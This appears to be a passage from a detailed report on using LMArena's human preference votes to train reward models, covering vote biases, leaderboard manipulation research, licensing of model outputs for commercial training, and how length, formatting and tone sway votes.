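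The voters' interests also shape the prompts. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that developers are overrepresented among the users, which may bring in too many puzzles and mathematics problems. In an earlier release of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mention *Star Trek* and none mention Chaucer. The site also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which excluded most work on long documents.

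It is less clear how much a different group of people would change the labels. The HUMAINE project, described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 participants from 22 demographic groups in the United States and the United Kingdom and weighted their judgements to match census data. Preferences between models differed more by age than by any other demographic factor. The main fields in Arena's data don't include the voter's age, so a builder who trains on the votes can't reweight them in the same way. Arena's voters may still be a good match for a company whose customers are mostly developers.

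### What "tie" and "both bad" mean

About 17% of the votes in Chen and colleagues' full log were "both bad" and 19% were ties, so more than a third had no winner. The HelpSteer3 labels that NVIDIA trained on include neither kind, so anyone combining the two datasets has to decide what to do with these arena votes.

Leaderboards usually treat both as a draw, as in chess, and move the two models' scores closer together. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested whether a draw shows that two models are equally good. They went through three sets of arena votes in order, predicting each result from the current scores and then updating the scores. Ignoring draws in the updates made the predictions 1–3% more accurate in relative terms, even though the predictions still covered draws. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made no difference. The improvement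 was small but appeared in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and scoring method.

They then had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. A draw was 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' scores had almost no effect on the chance of a draw. For example, if someone asks for the capital of France, two models of very different ability will both answer correctly.

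This explains ties better than it explains "both bad". Chen and colleagues found slightly fewer "both bad" votes on easy English prompts, at 14.7%, than across their whole sample, at 17.1%. They describe a "both bad" vote with a threshold $r$, the lowest quality the voter will accept. If $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the qualities of the two answers as the voter perceives them, the voter rejects both when

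$$\max(q_A, q_B) < r.$$

A tie is evidence that the voter saw little difference between the two answers. A "both bad" vote records only that the voter found both answers poor, so one can still be much better than the other.

Voters also became harder to satisfy over time. Chen and colleagues looked at pairs of models whose versions never changed, such as dated snapshots and models with published weights. For the same pair, the share of "both bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, it went from 15.5% to 23.3% and rose in every pair. Harder prompts don't seem to be the cause, since the share also rose by 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts. Among returning voters, it rose by 1.90 points a month compared with their own earlier votes, and newcomers were harsher the later they arrived. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger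 model's share showed no trend in 2024.

A vote for A or B can therefore keep its meaning longer than a "both bad" vote. The log ends in August 2024. If the drift continued at the same pace, the share of "both bad" votes on an unchanged pair would have risen by five or six points during the 14 weeks of the 140k release. The problem would be larger for anyone who pooled this release with older ones and used "both bad" as a fixed standard of quality.

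### Rankings, labels and uneven sampling

Arena ranks models with the Bradley-Terry formula, which conventional reward models also use, but it fits one number per model instead of one per answer. For votes with a winner, the method in Chiang and colleagues amounts to choosing scores $\xi$ that minimise

$$\sum_t \frac{1}{P(i_t, j_t)} \left[-\log \sigma(\xi_{i_t} - \xi_{j_t})\right],$$

where vote $t$ preferred model $i_t$ to model $j_t$, and $P(i_t, j_t)$ is the probability that the site showed that pair. The leaderboard then rescales the scores so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A lead of 10 points means that the higher model should win about 51.4% of the time.

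With gaps this small, a few votes can change the order. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing two votes, 0.003% of the total, changed which model ranked first. In those votes, people had preferred much weaker models, Vicuna-13b and StripedHyena-Nous-7B, to GPT-4-0125-preview. Without those votes, GPT-4-0125-preview overtook another version of GPT-4. Even if both votes were mistakes, two wrong labels among tens of thousands would hardly affect a reward model.

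Dividing by $P$ accounts for the site showing some pairs more often than others. Chiang and colleagues concentrated votes on models of similar strength, where the order was least certain. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, also allows the site to sample new and leading models more often. Singh and colleagues estimated that in early 2025 one model from Google or OpenAI could appear in up to 34% of a day's battles (comparisons between two models), while the maximum for the small company Reka was 3.3%.

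The weights correct for this on the leaderboard, but not for a reward model trained on the raw votes. Its training data contains more answers from the frequently sampled models, and if one of these usually wins, the reward model may learn to reward that model's traits instead of whatever made its answers better. A builder can reduce the risk by limiting the votes per model. The preference for evenly matched models also helps by producing more of the close comparisons that NVIDIA's filter removed from HelpSteer3.

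### Careless and hostile votes

Visitors come to use the models for free, and the site doesn't reward them for voting carefully. Zhao and colleagues simulated what happens if some of them vote at random. They took a public release of 55,000 votes on 64 models, assumed all the votes were honest, and replaced a share of them with random ones. Of the three models they tracked, Llama-2-13b-chat rose from 39th to 34th place with 10% random votes, Mistral-7b-instruct fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7b-chat stayed in 21st.

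The shifts look large partly because the three models together appear in less than 10% of the records, so their scores are based on few votes. The effect on labels is easier to estimate. When the honest vote would have picked a winner, a random choice between A and B matches it half the time. If 10% of votes were careless, about 5% of such labels would therefore be wrong. These errors matter, but they don't favour any particular kind of answer. Zhao and colleagues could not estimate how many votes on the real site are careless. They also saw little hope of identifying individual careless votes afterwards, because careful voters disagree so often.

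Hostile voters try to move a particular model up or down. When 10% of the votes in the same simulation went to the target model, Llama-2-7b-chat rose to 17th place and Mistral-7b-instruct to 29th. In October 2024, Zhao and colleagues also showed that a program could get past the site's bot detection and vote. They submitted only ties to limit the damage.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimated that about a thousand votes could alter the ranking in an offline copy of the arena. That is less than 1% of the number of votes in the 140k release. The researchers worked with the site's developers on new defences, which by their analysis make an attack much more expensive.

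*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested more ways to manipulate such rankings, using more than 100,000 arena votes: dishonest votes, prompts that suit one model, and extra copies of other models. Each method could raise some models by 15 to 20 places, and a combination could raise one by up to 45. Gains of two or three places required less than 2% of the votes. Only the dishonest votes produce false labels. If someone asks many questions in a language that one model handles well and then votes honestly, the ranking and the mix of prompts change, but each label is still correct.

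*Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) calculates how many false votes one model's lead over another can withstand. A lead of $\Delta$ votes survives up to $\Delta - 1$ forged votes or $\lceil \Delta/2 \rceil - 1$ flipped ones, since each flipped vote reduces the lead by two. For example, a lead of 100 votes survives 99 forged votes or 49 flipped ones. These limits can support a claim about which model is ahead, but they don't identify the false votes, so they don't help clean a training set.

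### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and Arena's reply

The best-known criticism of the arena is about the companies that submit models to it. Singh and colleagues made it after examining 2 million battles and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the arena. Arena replied to each of their main charges, accepting some of the recommendations and disputing much of the evidence.

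**Private testing.** Singh and colleagues found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model under code names and then published only the best one. Meta had 27 such versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4. Scores based on a limited number of votes depend partly on luck, so the best of several scores is too high on average. The paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena replied that these figures came from an arbitrary choice of variance. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

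The Cohere team also entered the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena pointed out that the confidence intervals, roughly 20 points either way, overlap. The gap can be noise and still affect rankings. If these are 95% intervals, the best of ten identical entries would score about 15 points too high on average, which is enough to gain a few places but far less than 100 points.

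New votes remove the effect of luck, but developers still gain an advantage by choosing the version that arena voters really like best. Arena sees this selection as a service to developers and users. Llama 4 showed the risk. The site said, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was a version customised for human preference.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the rules were public. Singh and colleagues called private testing an unstated policy, while Arena pointed to its March 2024 rules, which allowed anonymous tests of unreleased models (LMSYS, 2024). But Arena also promised to state explicitly that companies may test several versions, which suggests that the old rules were unclear on this. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, explicitly allows this and marks the scores of such models as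 preliminary until enough new votes come in.

A vote for a customised model's answer still records a visitor's real preference. But customised models add more answers designed to please arena voters, and a reward model trained on the votes will learn from whatever made those answers popular.

**Unequal access to data.** A company that serves its own model to the arena sees every prompt the model receives, so it gets more data when it enters more versions or when the arena samples its models more often. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all arena data and Google 19.2%, while 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9%. Arena objected that the last figure left out open-weight models, such as Llama and Gemma, and that open models had 40.9% of the battles. The paper counts open-weight models separately, at 29.7%. Its two groups add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's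 figure, so the disagreement is mostly about what counts as open. Arena also said that it shows the best models more often, whichever company made them, to give users a better experience.

Singh and colleagues also found that the site had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it listed only 47 as retired. Arena agreed to mark retired models clearly and introduced a new policy for recording them in June 2025. For someone who trains on a public release, unequal access is mainly a competitive disadvantage, since the largest companies have far more of this data than anyone can download.

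**Gains from training on arena data.** Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on equal amounts of data, with 0%, 30% and 70% of it from the arena. They tested the copies on Arena Hard, whose 500 prompts come from arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge. Against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Singh and colleagues conclude that arena data mainly improves results on the arena.

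Arena replied that Arena Hard is a fixed test judged by a language model, so the result does not show that a model would gain as much when judged by human voters. The objection is fair, although Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between Arena Hard and the arena's rankings. MMLU is also a weak test of whether the improvement carries over to other uses. Training on chat data adds little factual knowledge, so a model could become much better at everyday requests without improving on multiple-choice questions. A better test would have used open-ended prompts from people who don't visit the arena.

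## Choosing the data that may be used commercially

LMArena released its 140k votes publicly, but NVIDIA trained its reward models on only part of them. Many of the answers come from closed models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose makers set conditions on how the text may be used. A company that plans to sell a model, or to release one that others may sell, has to select a commercially usable subset. This subset contains the records whose prompts, answers and labels it judges that the licences and terms allow it to use for training a commercial model. Companies interpret these licences and terms differently because courts have not settled most of the legal questions.

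### The rights in one record

A preference record combines text from several writers, and each part can come with its own conditions.

| Part | HelpSteer3 | Arena 140k |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | CC0-1.0 (ShareGPT) or ODC-BY (WildChat) | CC-BY-4.0 |
| The two answers | From models that allow commercial use, or under contract | Each provider's terms |
| Earlier assistant turns | Rewritten by models from the same pool | Each provider's terms |
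| Human label | CC-BY-4.0 | Released with the dataset |

The arena column follows *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), which uses the votes to study how language models judge answers. Its data release includes preference labels and model names but omits the prompts and answers, to stay within these terms. Stanford AIMS Lab lists the whole dataset as CC-BY-4.0. Both descriptions can be right, since a publisher can license only the rights it holds. LMArena can let people reuse the votes it collected, but it can't waive OpenAI's conditions on o3's answers.

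A dataset's stated licence can also be wrong because it omits conditions on the data it was made from. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, describes a training set called Tamil Alpaca, whose page gives its licence as GPL-3.0, which permits commercial use. But the original Stanford Alpaca data has a non-commercial licence, and its creators ask that models trained on it be used only for research. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) points out that Alpaca's answers came from OpenAI's GPT models, so the GPL-3.0 label omits OpenAI's conditions as well as Stanford's.

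Labels written by a language model are also subject to that model's terms of use. Wang and colleagues rate four open preference datasets, including UltraFeedback and Skywork-Preference, as only partly suitable for commercial use, and all four contain labels from language models. An arena vote comes from a person, so it is usually the part of the record least likely to restrict commercial use.

The strictest published rule comes from LLM-jp, a Japanese project that trains open models from scratch. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) rules out a dataset if its makers used GPT, Claude or Llama at any stage the team can trace, even if the dataset itself has a permissive licence. The team applied this rule to FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages chosen for their educational value. Llama didn't write any of the pages, but FineWeb-Edu's makers had used Llama 3 to label examples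 for the classifier that chose them. The LLM-jp team therefore had Qwen3-32B relabel the same 450,000 examples, trained a new classifier, and ran it over 24.5 billion documents, which took 128 GPUs about a day and a half.

By that standard, a builder who selects arena votes by category also needs to check the category labels, because LMArena (2025) once used Llama 3 to assign them.

### What the providers allow

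OpenAI's *Business Terms* assign whatever rights it has in the output to the customer, but prohibit using that output to "develop any artificial intelligence models that compete with our products and services". An OpenAI services agreement dated 1 May 2025, two weeks after the first votes in the 140k release, repeats both rules but adds what it calls a "Permitted Exception". OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which cover individual users, also forbid using output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI".

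According to Liu and colleagues at LLM-jp, Anthropic's commercial terms similarly require customers to get express approval before using its services to build competing products or train competing models. A company could therefore ask for permission. Google's terms for its hosted Gemini models are separate from the licences on its downloadable Gemma models, so permission to use Gemma's answers does not extend to Gemini's.

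For models with published weights, the conditions depend on the licence:

| Licence | Examples | Conditions that matter to a builder |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma 4 26B | No rule against training other models on the answers |
| MIT | DeepSeek-V3.2 | The same |
| Llama community licences | Llama 3.1, 3.3 and 4 | Naming rule for released models trained on the answers (3.1 and 4); very large services need Meta's authorisation |
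| Google's Gemma terms | Gemma 2 | Google's own conditions on use |
| Qwen and DeepSeek licence agreements | Qwen2.5 72B | Conditions on use and redistribution |

The Llama threshold is 700 million monthly users, so it affects almost nobody. The naming rule is a bigger obstacle for a company with its own brand, because the company has to put "Llama" in the new model's name.

Which row applies depends on the specific model, not just its developer. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test set for reward models, lists the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 under Qwen's own licence agreement and the 14-billion-parameter version under Apache 2.0. Whether an OpenAI model's answers can be used also depends on which model wrote them. OpenAI released GPT-OSS-120B under Apache 2.0, and NVIDIA used that model to create and grade some of the training data for *Nemotron 3 Ultra*.

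Commercially usable data may also come with obligations. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on another language model, used an NVIDIA dataset partly generated by Qwen and DeepSeek models. Anyone who distributes a model trained on that dataset is subject to requirements in the Qwen and DeepSeek licence agreements. A builder who wants to release a reward model under plain Apache 2.0, as NVIDIA did with its first two, has to check both whether the licences allow training and what they require of the finished model.

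### HelpSteer3: clearing the rights first

NVIDIA settled most of these licensing questions before annotators labelled any HelpSteer3 data. Most of the 17 models in its pool had suitable licences, but Codestral 22B and Mistral Large 2 did not. NVIDIA signed a contract with Mistral that let it use the two models' answers and release them under a commercially permissive licence, and it chose CC-BY-4.0.

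The pool contains no GPT, Claude, Gemini or Llama models, although Llama was one of the best-known open-weight families in August 2024. Llama's licence may be the reason, but Wang and colleagues don't explain the omission. They did accept Gemma 2, which Google had released under its own terms. LLM-jp asks for an open-source licence, so the two teams would accept different models.

Wang and colleagues also replaced ChatGPT's earlier turns, although no annotator would judge them. They left the users' messages unchanged, including any text users had pasted from ChatGPT.

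*Agaram 2.5B* has a looser rule for a similar problem, which let closed models such as Claude and GPT write the user's side of training conversations but allowed only open-weight models to write the assistant's replies. The reasoning seems to be that the new model learns to imitate the replies and not the questions. A reward model doesn't learn to imitate either answer, so by the same reasoning the distinction between user and assistant text would matter less, but NVIDIA still kept to the stricter rule.

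The method is expensive because each record needs new answers and new annotators. However, NVIDIA can release the resulting data, and anyone who trains on it has fewer conditions to check.

### The arena set: filtering afterwards

LMArena showed its visitors whatever models it had on the site, so a builder can only remove records after the fact. A careful filter would work as follows:

1. Look up the exact version of both models that answered, and the terms that apply to each. Keep the vote only if both allow the intended use.
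2. Find out which model wrote each earlier assistant turn in the context, and apply the same test. Drop the vote if the writer of any turn is unknown.
3. Meet the dataset's own terms. For CC-BY-4.0, this means crediting LMArena, linking to the licence and stating what has changed.

The second step matters mainly for votes with an evaluation order above 1, where the context can contain other models' text. Suppose the visitor who wanted a hiking list preferred list B, which o3 wrote. If Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3 then write the two shorter versions, the second vote passes the first step, but the context still contains o3's list. NVIDIA had another model rewrite ChatGPT's turns, but the builder can't do that with o3's list because the visitor voted on revisions of the original.

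LMArena's session identifier helps connect a later vote with the earlier ones. If an earlier vote is missing from the release, the builder may be unable to tell who wrote the text carried over from earlier in the conversation.

NVIDIA has documented only part of such a procedure. The model cards for its first Nemotron 3 reward model (NVIDIA, 2025) and its second, *Qwen3-Nemotron-235B-A22B-GenRM-2603* (NVIDIA, 2026), both describe the arena data with the words "commercial-friendly models only". *Nemotron 3 Nano*, *Nemotron 3 Super* and the recipe documentation in NVIDIA's *RLHF (Stage 3)* mention commercially friendly subsets in their descriptions of the training data.

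This wording makes clear that NVIDIA filtered by model, and "only" implies that both answers had to pass. NVIDIA probably also checked earlier turns, given how carefully the HelpSteer3 team removed ChatGPT's text from the context. None of these descriptions gives the accepted licences, the models that passed or the number of votes that remained.

NVIDIA has released preference data from this work as Nemotron-RLHF-GenRM-v1. It recommends this dataset, along with HelpSteer3 and HelpSteer2, to developers who want to train a reward model. In the card for Ultra's reward model, NVIDIA (2026) describes the model's preference blend as an updated version of Nemotron-RLHF-GenRM-v1 and announces a second release, Nemotron-RLHF-GenRM-v2. If the released records keep the original prompts, a developer can match them against the public 140k release to work out which models passed.

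### How much data survives

A simple calculation shows how quickly the first step shrinks the data. The 140k release covers 53 models. Suppose the site had paired them evenly and the builder accepted 20 of them. The share of votes in which both models pass would be

$$\frac{20 \times 19}{53 \times 52} = \frac{380}{2756} \approx 14\%.$$

About 17,700 of the 128,287 votes that Stanford AIMS Lab counts would remain. If about a third of those were ties or "both bad", as in the older log that Chen and colleagues studied, between 11,000 and 12,000 would have a winner. HelpSteer3 has about 40,000 samples, so the arena votes would be the smaller part of the human data.

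The share of data that survives is roughly proportional to the square of the number of accepted models. It would be 32% with 30 accepted models and 3% with 10. A single decision about a licence can therefore remove a lot of data. If 5 of the 20 accepted models were Llama models and the builder rejected them, the share would drop from 14% to under 8%.

Later votes would pass less often. If the inherited text came from an accepted model 20 times in 53, only about 5% of second votes would pass both checks. The true figure would probably be lower, because the site carries the winning answer forward and the strongest closed models win often.

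The real arena does not pair models evenly. Singh and colleagues estimate that, in an earlier period, open-weight and fully open-source models together received 38.6% of the arena's data. If the site had paired models independently of their licences, about 15% of votes would have been between two such models, which is close to the illustration. The real share could be higher because the site tends to match models of similar strength, which should produce more pairs of open models. The usable share could be lower because some open-weight models have licences that a careful builder would reject. Arena reports that more than half of the models on its text leaderboard have an open or non-proprietary licence, but this counts each model once, however many votes it received.

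### How the filter changes the data

The filter removes every comparison that includes a leading closed model. In the illustration, 38% of votes compare two excluded models and 48% compare an excluded model with an accepted one. The second group may be the greater loss, because it contains people's judgements of how an open model's answer to their own question compared with a closed model's.

The filter keeps some of the newer answers that give the arena data its advantage. For example, the 140k release includes answers from Qwen3-235B-A22B, which Alibaba released under Apache 2.0. But removing the closed models' answers widens the gap in quality between the training data and a strong current policy.

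Removing the closed models also changes the mix of styles. Each developer's models differ in features such as answer length and how often they use headings and lists, and the styles of the remaining families become more common in the data. This increases the risk that the reward model learns a family's style, and discarding votes to limit the number per model does more harm when so few votes are left.

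The prompts should change less. The site chooses its models without regard to the visitor's question, so first votes on accepted models should cover much the same topics as other first votes. The exception is long conversations that continue after a vote, which the check on earlier turns removes most often.

It is hard to tell how much any of this affects the finished reward model. *Nemotron 3 Nano* shows the model improving on two public benchmarks and an internal test during training, but the model was trained on the whole blend. A direct test would compare a reward model trained on the filtered votes with one trained on a random sample of the same size, drawn from all votes with a winner. LLM-jp's data management system allows for experiments like this because it has a category for datasets that the project may use to train internal models but not public ones.

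First-turn prompts from the excluded votes can still be used in RLHF, because the policy writes its own answers. These prompts are licensed under CC-BY-4.0 and contain no model-written text unless the visitor pasted some in. A builder could also use accepted models to generate new answers to them and pay annotators to compare the answers, producing a dataset like HelpSteer3.

NVIDIA has also added other data. *Nemotron 3 Super* mentions more recently collected human preferences, and the training blend in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* again includes newly collected preference data, but *Nemotron-Cascade 2* reused the blend from *Nemotron 3 Nano* without such additions. NVIDIA can choose the models when it collects new comparisons, so it can get recent answers without depending on which ones the arena showed.

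### Do the terms bind someone who only downloads the data?

A contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it, and there is a good argument that a company that downloads arena votes has not agreed to OpenAI's terms. OpenAI addresses its *Business Terms* to a customer and the customer's users, and it defines output as what the service returns for their own input, which excludes responses to other users. The company that downloads the votes never sent OpenAI the prompts. By this argument, LMArena may have obligations to OpenAI, but they don't pass to the company.

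Copyright can bind people who never agreed to a contract, because anyone who copies a protected work needs permission. But United States law protects only works with a human author, so a model's answer may have no copyright. OpenAI allows for this in its terms, where it assigns its rights in the output "if any".

*Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* takes the opposite view. It treats commercial models trained on public collections of GPT answers as violating OpenAI's terms, and it develops a way to detect whether a model was trained on a given dataset. It uses the violation to motivate the method and does not examine who accepted the terms, so it is weak evidence on the legal question. It does show that some people reject the downloader's argument and are working on ways to detect whether a company has trained on such data.

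A large company that downloads the data has probably also accepted some version of OpenAI's terms, because its employees are likely to have OpenAI accounts. Whether those terms cover answers that OpenAI generated for someone else depends on how a court would read the definition of output. The definition in the *Business Terms* favours the company, but few legal departments would want to test it for a few thousand extra votes.

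Even where a restriction clearly applies to a dataset, it is uncertain whether it also applies to a model trained on that dataset. *Agaram 2.5B* argues that a trained model is not a copy or adaptation of its training data, and on that basis releases its model under Apache 2.0 despite the non-commercial Alpaca data. It presents this as a position and "not a settled legal question". It also concedes that the argument doesn't address the conditions a provider attaches to using its service. OpenAI's clause is one of those conditions.

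NVIDIA has been more cautious, at least with its embedding model NV-Embed, which turns text into numbers for search. *The Commercial Tax* (2026) quotes a company representative who said NVIDIA had trained the model on non-commercial datasets and so "could not declare it's commercial model". The paper identifies a Microsoft search dataset as the likely cause. NVIDIA evidently treated the limit on the data as applying to the model too, which helps explain why it filtered the arena votes.

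NVIDIA does use some data prepared with closed models. Its card for Ultra's reward model lists private data from third parties, including search-training data for which the suppliers used Gemini 3 and GPT-5. The card doesn't give the conditions of that use. A supplier may have had permission, or may have used the models for a purpose that their terms allow. The filter on the arena votes therefore probably reflects a judgement about that particular dataset and is not evidence of a general ban.

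### Does a reward model compete?

OpenAI's clause covers only models that compete with its products, and a reward model doesn't much resemble a competitor. It writes no answers for users, and it is trained to predict how a human judged GPT's text, not to reproduce that text. A builder could argue that this is closer to training a spam filter on emails than to copying a chatbot.

OpenAI's *Business Terms* contain an exception that might cover reward models. Customers may use output to develop models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", as long as they don't distribute the models or make them commercially available to others. A Bradley-Terry reward model could plausibly qualify. It is less clear whether a generative one does, because it writes long analyses, though its purpose is still to score. NVIDIA publishes its reward models for commercial use, so it could not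 have relied on this exception for them.

A company that keeps its reward model private has a better case, but only when the reward model is considered alone. The clause forbids using output to develop competing models, and the main purpose of a reward model is to train a policy. If that policy is a general chatbot, it competes directly with ChatGPT, and GPT's answers have contributed indirectly to its development. A court could decide that this contribution is too indirect to count, or that "develop" covers every stage of the work. A reward model would avoid this problem if it only sorted a company's internal support tickets, but not if it were used for RLHF.

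Testing is less contentious than training. *RewardBench 2* includes answers from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in its test set and describes this as permissible under the providers' terms. On that reading, a builder could keep some of the excluded arena votes to test whether the reward model, trained only on accepted models' answers, can judge answers from models absent from its training data. The reading is less secure if the builder uses the results to choose between versions of a commercial model, since that choice is also part of developing the model.

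## How length, formatting and tone affect arena votes

Arena visitors tend to choose longer answers with more lists and bold text, and a reward model trained on their votes can learn to reward these features regardless of the answer's content. Arena uses a regression called style control to estimate the effect of length and formatting on votes separately from the effect of which model answered.

### How style control works

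LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced the method in August 2024. The leaderboard already used a Bradley-Terry regression with one score per model. Style control adds a term for each difference in style between the two answers:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the scores of the two models, $z_k$ is the difference between the answers in feature $k$, and $\gamma_k$ is the weight of that feature. The regression estimates all the scores and weights together. LMSYS chose four features: the length in tokens and the numbers of headings, list items and bold phrases. For a feature with the values $f_A$ and $f_B$, the difference is

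$$z = \text{normalise}\left(\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}\right).$$

Dividing the difference by the sum gives 20 extra tokens more weight in a 20-token answer than in a 500-token one. After normalisation, a difference of 1 means one standard deviation across all votes. The fitted coefficients were 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text.

Suppose a visitor asks for a packing list for a week's hiking. Answer A has 600 tokens, 3 headings, 12 list items and 6 bold phrases. Answer B has 300 tokens, 1 heading, 4 list items and 2 bold phrases. The difference between the answers divided by their sum is 300/900, or 0.33, for length and 0.5 for each of the other features. If each of these values is one standard deviation, the style terms add up to 0.323. Between two equally strong models, this gives answer A a 58% chance of winning, the same advantage as a lead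 of about 56 points on the leaderboard. Length accounts for about three quarters of this advantage.

Because A was already more likely to win, its model gains less from winning the visitor's vote with style control than without it, while B's model would gain more from winning.

In 2024, controlling for length and formatting moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th on the leaderboard, Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Controlling for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus only to 14th, so formatting affected some models' ranks despite its small coefficients. These coefficients also depend on which other variables are in the regression. Removing length raised the coefficient for lists from 0.031 to 0.111, because longer answers usually contain more lists.

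### Later estimates

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* gave similar values in April 2025, and when LMArena released the 140k votes that July, it described the coefficients as fairly stable over time. The newest estimates come from a much smaller site. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train a chat model from the same NVIDIA base model. People then compared the models using a voting procedure copied from the arena. In a second round, people compared versions that the agents had trained further using those votes.

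| Feature | Arena, August 2024 | Arena, April 2025 | RSI Arena, first round (95% interval) | RSI Arena, second round (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.029 | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

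The RSI Arena estimates are imprecise because they come from only 795 and 1,096 votes, and both intervals for length include Arena's 2024 value. Lists had a clearly larger effect on RSI Arena than on Arena. In the first round, the longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Some of the models often gave very short answers, so many of these votes probably compared a full answer with an incomplete one.

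Liu (2026) tested how well style alone predicts the winner in the 140k release. A regression on 11 surface features, such as word count and bold text, ranked a random winning answer above a random losing one 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For pairs of models with similar win rates, the figure was 58.5%. The coefficient for word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14 in these pairs, which suggests that much of the apparent effect of length comes from stronger models writing longer answers.

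A larger study, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), found a bigger role for formatting. It analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, the French government's arena. With the other formatting features held equal, a difference of one standard deviation in bold text raised the odds of winning by 19%, enough to turn an even chance into 54%. Controlling for length and several measures of language reduced the figure for bold text to 11%, and the figure for length was 8%. The study standardised absolute differences instead of relative ones, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Arena's coefficients.

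In the regression on formatting alone, bold text raised the odds by 30% in single-turn votes and by 7% in votes after several turns. Visitors decide whether to continue a conversation, so the difference may come from the kinds of question they ask. Whatever the cause, anyone who keeps only single-turn votes to simplify the reward model's input is keeping the votes that bold text affects most.

### Tone and apparent authority

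LMArena's April 2025 analysis added emoji and tone to the regression. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sorted each model's replies into five tones from very negative to very positive. One very positive reply opened by calling the visitor's question "very specific and delightful". The coefficients were 0.029 for a very positive tone, 0.015 for positive, −0.026 for neutral and −0.043 for negative. These are small compared with the 0.238 for length, and the coefficient for emoji was close to zero.

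Raw win rates show larger differences. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time, though these figures don't control for which models wrote the answers. Surprisingly, very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time. Arena interprets these results as a general preference for emotional expressiveness. Accuracy may also play a part, since in Arena's example of a very negative answer, the model bluntly and correctly tells a visitor that Egypt has never crossed the Golden Gate Bridge.

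The best-known case of a model tuned to please arena voters is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Meta's April 2025 announcement, quoted by Willison, gave an arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that this version was described as optimised for "conversationality". It ranked second, or fifth with style control, according to The Decoder. Developers could download only a different version. When LMArena added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, it came 32nd, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

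LMArena promised to release more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles for public review, according to a statement quoted by Willison. Arena's April 2026 policy goes further by restricting listings to generally available models.

The experimental version fell only three places under style control, which adjusts for length and formatting, so these explain little of the gap. It fell further when LMArena also controlled for tone and emoji. The rest of the gap could come from unmeasured features, such as humour, or from real differences in quality. Removing the effects of length and formatting from a reward model's training labels can therefore leave much of a deliberately pleasing style in place.

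Citations can make an answer look reliable even when they don't support it. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes on models that search the web. Answers with more citations were more likely to win (coefficient 0.209). For about 800 conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported the claim next to it. The number of irrelevant citations predicted a win almost as strongly as the number of supporting ones (coefficients 0.27 and 0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

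Visitors may not open the links. Models that search more might also write better answers and include more citations of both kinds, which Miroyan and colleagues can't rule out because they did not vary the citations experimentally. The problem should be smaller in the 140k release, which comes from the text arena, where most answers don't cite web pages.

Loading time may also affect votes. Scale AI, which recruited many of the HelpSteer3 annotators, runs its own arena, and its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that users preferred answers that took longer to load. The report suggests that users may associate the wait with more thorough work. Users also tended to prefer longer answers. An answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter.

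### Whether voters notice errors

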